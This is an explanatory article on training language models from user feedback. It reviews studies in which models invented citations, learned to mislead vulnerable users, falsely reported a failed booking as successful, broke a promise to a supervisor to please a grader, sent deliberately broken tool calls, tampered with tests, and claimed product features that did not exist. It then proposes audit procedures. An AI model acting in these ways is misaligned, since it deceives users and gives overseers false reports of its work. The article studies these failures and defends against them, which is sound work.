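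The further training raised the rate of made-up citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models, but not in the three base models. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of citations, not whether the sources existed. It ranked the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

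One would expect this if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. But before collecting the data, Naboulsi predicted that the rise would be greatest where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it wasn't. Further training also teaches models to follow instructions, so they may invent citations simply because someone asked for them. Naboulsi concludes that the reward may have caused the fake citations, but that proving it would require changing the reward during training. The rates are also uncertain, because an AI judge sometimes failed to confirm real sources.

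### Learning which users to mislead

In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the model knew nothing about the person who would judge its answer. A chatbot often knows a good deal about its user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might learn from that. (Carroll was later one of the three critics of the experiment by Wen and colleagues.)

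Researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models playing the users. In one of four settings, users talked about personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. A few were easily influenced and gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the model learned to encourage them while giving suitable advice to the rest, because it could get the most reward only by treating the two groups differently.

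The 2% result comes from that setting alone. No real people gave ratings in the study, and the researchers had written clues about each user's character into the conversations. The effect persisted when they removed explicit statements that a user was gullible, but real users may give weaker clues.

In a second setting, which is more relevant to unnoticed errors, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This didn't depend on users being gullible, because none of them could see what had happened.

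Williams and colleagues then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after training, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

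In principle, a model could learn to bluff selectively in the same way, although Williams and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose 30% of users are experts who catch 80% of bluffs, and the others catch 10%. Experts give bluffs an average rating of −0.6, and everyone else gives them +0.8. The model gets the highest ratings if it admits ignorance to experts and bluffs to the rest, averaging 0.56 over all the questions it can't answer, compared with 0.38 if it bluffs to everyone. A developer that relied on accountants to test its bookkeeping chatbot would then see few of the bluffs that its other customers get.

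### Following the grader's preferences

Many models now learn partly from automated graders, such as programs that test their code, and a model may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure this tendency. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training.

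The researchers created thousands of false documents, such as news articles and training manuals, about what different parties want. They then trained one copy of the model on documents saying that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. If each copy uses the quotation marks it was taught the grader prefers, the model is probably responding to its belief about the grader. Training it only on documents about the grader's preference would be less informative, because the model might assume that users shared that preference.

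Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

The researchers also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its coding task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate before it had read any of the documents was close to 87%, so most of the difference came from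 the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

In the experiment, an automated grader scores the model's work in training, while the users are programmers who rely on AI tools. The experiment deliberately gave the grader and the users opposing preferences, and later versions of the model tended to follow the grader against the users' wishes. The study therefore doesn't show that models learn to please users or to exploit the errors that users miss.

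A grader may also catch many more errors than a user. One that runs a hundred tests on a program can find bugs that no customer would notice, and a model that tries to pass those tests may write better code. The danger is greater when the grader is a reward model that the developer trained on user ratings, because it may also give high scores to answers with errors that users miss. A model that has learned to get high scores from it might keep bluffing convincingly, even to an expert who would prefer "I don't know".

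*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also examines models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by changing the tests. On one coding choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in a cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. These differences suggest that the method measures a real tendency, but the evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model family. Most of the tasks were also short and simple.

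### A preference model that didn't follow the ratings

Biased ratings don't always produce an equally biased model. *Who's in Charge?* found that users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations above average, then tested whether a preference model (also called a reward model) shared that bias.

The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead a model to disempower the user, for example by settling a moral question on the user's behalf, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each of these, and another Claude model judged which responses would disempower the user. A standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best response from groups of increasing size.

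Suppose 40% of responses are disempowering and the preference model picks the best of four. If it always scores disempowering responses higher, it will pick one 87% of the time. If it always scores them lower, it will pick one only when all four are disempowering, which happens 3% of the time. If its scores are unrelated to disempowerment, the share stays at 40%. *Who's in Charge?* found that the standard model was close to this last case, so picking from larger groups did not change the share much.

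This is good evidence that a bias in users' ratings need not carry over directly to the preference model a developer trains with. It is only partly reassuring, because the preference model didn't discourage the behaviour either. The test also used artificial conversations and an AI judge that sometimes classified similar responses differently. Picking the best of 32 responses is a gentler test than reinforcement learning, which can make a response common even if the model almost never wrote it before. The test didn't cover ordinary factual errors, so a preference model could pass it and still favour a confident answer with the wrong date.

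Developers combine user ratings with other rewards, which might keep the bias from carrying over. In the bluffing example, users catch 20% of bluffs, so a bluff earns +0.6 on average. On the same scale, a bluff earns −0.8 from reviewers who catch 90%. If the two rewards are combined, bluffing earns a positive reward on average only when user ratings make up more than 57% of the total weight. A developer that gives user ratings more weight, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update, can exceed that share even if people rate the same way as before.

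## Training on persistence, hindsight and verified outcomes

To train on deployment data without rewarding convincing mistakes, a developer must decide which signals to use, how long to wait for them, what to do with answers that draw no reaction, and which independent checks to add. The table shows how each kind of signal would treat an answer like the practice manager's summary.

| Signal | Typical wait | Effect on a wrong answer that looks right |
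|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | Seconds | Rewards it |
| User's next message | Minutes | Usually none, sometimes a small reward |
| Accepted code still in place | Minutes to hours | Rewards it |
| Simulated consequence | None | Penalises it if the simulation has the right facts |
| Audit against the source | Days | Penalises it if the reviewer catches it |
| Real outcome | Days to years | Penalises it if someone can link the outcome to the answer |

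User reactions that seem interchangeable as training signals can produce very different chatbot behaviour. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used conversations between the public and Meta's BlenderBot. For each reply, the chatbot wrote 20 candidates, and a classifier picked the one most likely to produce a chosen reaction. When the chosen reaction was that the user wrote back, 24.5% of replies were controversial, compared with 17% for the ordinary chatbot, perhaps because provoked people answer. When it was a joyful message of at least five words, the share fell to 8.5%, but neither signal measured whether the chatbot was right.

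### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on programmers' reactions to it. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Programmers use the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
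3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

Because of this speed, nearly all the training data comes from the version that Cursor is about to change. Jackson and colleagues warn that data from older versions would make training harder and could push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Each round needs a lot of data because the rewards are noisy.

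In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The account doesn't give the underlying rates, the margins of error, or how long an edit had to stay to count as kept. Some programmers may also have complained less because the tool responded faster.

These figures are reasonable evidence that programmers preferred the new version, but they don't show whether it made fewer hidden mistakes. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 edits used to persist, 700 of them correct and 100 with a bug nobody had noticed. A 2.28% increase brings the total to about 818. The persistence figure would be the same whether the 18 extra edits were all correct or all had hidden bugs. CursorBench might reveal the difference, if it tests for that kind of bug.

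### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer twice learned to protect its score without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. To read a file or run a command, the model sends a request called a tool call. Cursor originally discarded any training example with a broken call, so Composer learned to send one when it was likely to fail a task. If success scores +1 and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 on average, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

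Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Programmers often want such questions, but the reward never made asking another one worse than editing. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did something similar when it talked users out of booking tickets.

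A developer that discards every answer that gets no user reaction leaves a similar gap. The model gets no penalty for a bluff that users believe and don't react to, so training still favours polished bluffs. Cursor could count every broken call as a failure because a broken call is always a fault, but counting every answer that gets no reaction as a failure would mostly penalise good answers.

### Are real users harder to fool than a simulation?

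Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating in a simulated environment simply earns a model a higher score, while people with work to finish are less forgiving, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. They add that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

The argument is strongest for faults that users can see. A tool that answers every request with a question will soon annoy people. Even so, monitoring exposed the clarifying questions, and the account doesn't describe users exposing either hack. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model by definition, provided the reward captures what users want, but that condition is in doubt for errors that users miss.

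Timing weakens the argument further. Most Composer sessions are short, and feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. That is long enough for a programmer to run the code and see it crash, but the bookkeeping firm's faulty notice-date function would still be in place and would probably earn a reward. A simulated task with a hidden test for a 1 May renewal would catch the error in seconds. A well-made simulation can check more strictly than real users whether code is correct, although users' reactions are better evidence of whether the model understood the request.

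Simulations also need protection against cheating. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained coding models on tasks scored by automated tests. Some models passed by looking up the published fix or tampering with the tests. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored each step the model took, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

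Cursor could wait longer before scoring an edit, but waiting conflicts with its need for fresh data. A bug found after 30 days could come from a version 144 releases old. Late discoveries may therefore be more useful as new test cases than as rewards.

Cursor expects feedback to become rarer and clearer as its agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits. But one mistake among hundreds of tool calls hardly changes the final reward. To correct such a mistake in Composer 2.5, a later model, someone first has to find it. Cursor then inserts a short hint where it happened, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act there as it would have with the hint.

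### Learning from users' next messages

Two teams that trained models on follow-up messages got quite different results. Peng and colleagues used 186,000 conversations to train a reward model to predict satisfaction. They then had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model write eight answers to each new prompt, and trained it towards the answer with the highest predicted satisfaction and away from the one with the lowest. The Llama model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, but only to 58.6 when it learned from answers written before training began. This supports Cursor's preference for fresh data.

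Liu and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini write better answers to old requests, and trained smaller models to imitate those answers. In one version, GPT-4o-mini could see the user's complaint. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B trained on answers to WildChat requests. MT-Bench contains short questions that people wrote for testing, and WildBench contains longer, harder requests from real users.

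| Answers used for training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered from scratch | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered using the complaint | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved answers to the short questions but made answers to the realistic ones much worse, probably because the trained model is given only the original request. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who just asked for pasta. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. A reward model trained on many users' complaints is less likely to copy one person's taste.

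Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the scoring. In real conversations where a revision made with the user's feedback fixed the problem and one made without it didn't, an AI judge preferred the successful revision only 34% of the time for a larger model and 54% for a smaller one. An AI judge also scored both of Liu's benchmarks and may have understated the benefit of feedback, but this doesn't explain why scores rose on one and fell on the other. Peng's gains are easier to trust because they include maths problems with known answers, where accuracy on one set rose from 83.6% to 87.9%. The studies used different models and methods, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to any single choice.

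A few unfair complaints in the training data can make a reward model much less likely to favor justified refusals. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of their data, where users had objected to a justified refusal. With the correction, the smaller of their two reward models scored the proper refusal above the alternative in 90.4% of test cases, compared with only 28.5% without it.

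None of these methods fully solves the problem of silence. Peng and colleagues dropped most neutral messages but relabelled about 12,000 as positive because the user had praised a similar exchange within two turns. If the manager had thanked the chatbot for its next answer about the cleaning contract, this rule could have marked the faulty summary as good.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely the model was to write each token before and after seeing the user's next message:

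A = log [P(token | conversation, next message) / P(token | conversation)]

Training makes tokens with a negative A less likely and tokens with a positive A more likely. If the user replies "I said YES or NO only", the extra words in the model's answer get a negative A. When the next message is about something else, A is usually close to zero, but it is occasionally slightly positive, particularly for tokens the model was unsure about. A guessed date could therefore get a small reward because the user changed the subject. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on conversations chosen for their feedback improved modestly on all five benchmarks. Training on a random selection of conversations helped on some benchmarks but slightly hurt performance on maths and coding.

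The Qwen Team gave no positive or negative score to neutral exchanges, which made up 76.6% of its data. But it still trained the model to reproduce them as ordinary text, so the model could copy an error that nobody had noticed. The method did raise the share of problems solved on one software repair test from 54.2% to 59.8%. The users were senior software engineers, who probably catch far more coding errors than most people.

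### Showing raters what happens next

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to improve the ratings themselves. In their method, hindsight simulation, a second model (the world model) simulates what happens after the user acts on the chatbot's advice, and the evaluator sees the result before rating the chatbot. The world model isn't given the advice, so the chatbot can't raise its rating just by making the user more optimistic.

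They tested this in a simulated shop. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see a table of prices and eight features for each product, but the customer had to ask about the features. Liang and colleagues measured the customer's real benefit, or utility, as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing.
- −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement.
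- Otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

If the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 and the customer paid $1,250 for another suitable one, the utility was 0.8.

A large Llama model played the customers and evaluators, and a smaller one learned from its ratings. When the evaluator rated the advice immediately, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but utility was −0.71. At least 71% of customers must therefore have bought something unsuitable when buying nothing would have been better. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When the evaluator rated with hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was higher, at 0.18.

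The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of chatbots trained in the two ways:

| Result | Immediate ratings | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, with the worse one slightly ahead. This is some of the clearest evidence that early ratings can mislead a developer, although the purchases were imaginary, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and the models are old.

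### What a simulation can't supply

The simulated shop had reliable outcomes because the researchers had written the product table. A simulation of the manager's cancellation would have to account for the ninety-day clause. If the world model reads the clause correctly, the simulation amounts to an audit. If it misreads the clause as the chatbot did, the simulated cleaning company accepts her notice on 1 June, and the wrong summary gets a good rating. Hindsight simulation removes much of the reward for persuasion, but it can't correct a mistake that both models make. It may still help when the world model is mediocre. When the small chatbot's own model ran the simulation, utility was 0.12, not far below the 0.18 with the larger model.

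Some mistakes have no visible consequence even in a simulation. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If the chatbot wrongly said that no television had 8K resolution, a customer who left without buying would have no reason to lower the rating. Blocked card payments hide mistakes in the same way.

The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference in value between two chatbots by at most:

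γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible values of a single step. With γ = 0.9 and values from −1 to 1, the limit is about 13 after three steps and 0.1 after 48. If each step is a month, starting in March, a simulation that stopped after one month would show a satisfied manager and no dispute.

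A developer should be careful about how it trains the world model. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a model that accurately predicted what would happen when a robot pushed an object. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occur in that situation. Training on the outcomes themselves instead moved at most 1.4 points onto them.

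### Rewards from real outcomes

When the outcome becomes known, a developer can reward the model for being right. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models to predict real events and scores the predictions once the outcomes are clear. The models became more accurate, and their stated confidence matched their results better. This works because the predictions don't affect the events, whereas the manager's dispute would not have happened if the model's summary had said 120 days.

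A bookkeeping developer could avoid the wait by collecting old contracts whose notice periods a court or the parties have already settled. The developer would have the model read each contract and reward it for giving the right date. Disputed contracts are probably harder than typical ones, so the results wouldn't give an error rate for ordinary customers.

A correction is much more useful than a pass or fail. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn without changes to their weights, compares the two. Its pass or fail came from checking a database against the right answer, so it was always accurate. *Learning on the Job* likens this result to a customer confirming that a problem is solved, but a customer can confirm this by mistake, as the manager would have in March. Developers should therefore treat a customer's confirmation as another rating. The cleaning company's letter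 in June is better evidence because it contains the right answer.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains agents to run simulated businesses, where a decision may help or hurt the business much later. The simulation can return to a given morning and let an agent try four times from there, with the same history and the same future chance events, so any difference in results comes from the agent's decisions. A developer can't replay a real customer's year this way, but could copy how the study divided its data. It used four businesses for training, a fifth for choosing prompts and settings, and a sixth, kept sealed until the end, for a single final test.

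### How much checking the reward needs

A few audits won't cancel out the reward for bluffing. In the earlier bluffing example, a bluff earns +0.6 on average and admitting ignorance earns 0. Suppose auditors check a random share a of the answers, catch every bluff among them, and replace the user's rating with a penalty of k. A bluff then earns, on average:

0.6 × (1 − a) − k × a

If the penalty k is 1, auditors must check more than 37.5% of answers before bluffing scores worse than admitting ignorance. If they can check only 1%, the penalty must be about 60, and penalties that large and rare would make training erratic. It is more practical to use ratings only for qualities that users can judge, such as tone and length, and to reward factual accuracy only where a test or a source can confirm it.

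An AI reviewer can check many more answers, but it may be least accurate where the developer needs it most. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge pairs of revisions, only one of which fixed a planted error. The model chose the correct revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, but 72.2% of the time when it needed the user's feedback to fix it. Giving the reviewer the contract and having people check some of its verdicts should reduce this weakness.

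### A procedure for training on deployment data

1. For each kind of task, write down which errors users can see. Use ratings and follow-up messages to improve what users can judge, and use tests, source documents or later outcomes for the rest.
2. Set a waiting time based on how long errors take to appear. An hour may do for crashes, but notice periods need months. If no complaint has come by then, record the result as unknown.
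3. Treat silence as missing data. Don't reward silent answers, penalise them or use them as examples to imitate unless someone has checked them. Track how often the model asks questions, refuses, or produces output that the system discards, because a sudden change may mean it has found a way to avoid being scored.
4. Before training, audit a random sample of all outputs, including silent ones, and keep it out of the training data, the reward model and the prompts. Use one part for routine checks and seal the rest for major decisions.
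5. After each round, compare the change in ratings with the change in audited accuracy.

The sealed part matters because, with frequent testing, some versions will look good by chance. If a developer tests 144 equally accurate versions in a month, and chance moves each result by about 0.7 percentage points, the best-scoring version will seem to have an error rate about 1.8 points lower than it really has.

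| Ratings | Audited accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rises | Continue |
| Rise | Flat or falls | Stop training on the ratings |
| Flat or fall | Rises | Read the complaints before changing anything |
| Flat or fall | Flat or falls | Return to the earlier version |

The developer needs to decide in advance what counts as a flat error rate. With 2,000 audited answers from each version and an error rate of about 5%, a difference of less than 1.4 percentage points could be due to chance.

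Ratings can also rise for a good reason while accuracy stays flat, for instance because answers have become easier to read. To check whether the new style makes errors harder to notice, the developer can plant the same errors in answers written in the old and new styles and ask users to look for them. Training can resume if users catch as many errors in the new style as in the old. If they catch fewer, the developer should go back to the last version whose audited accuracy had improved.
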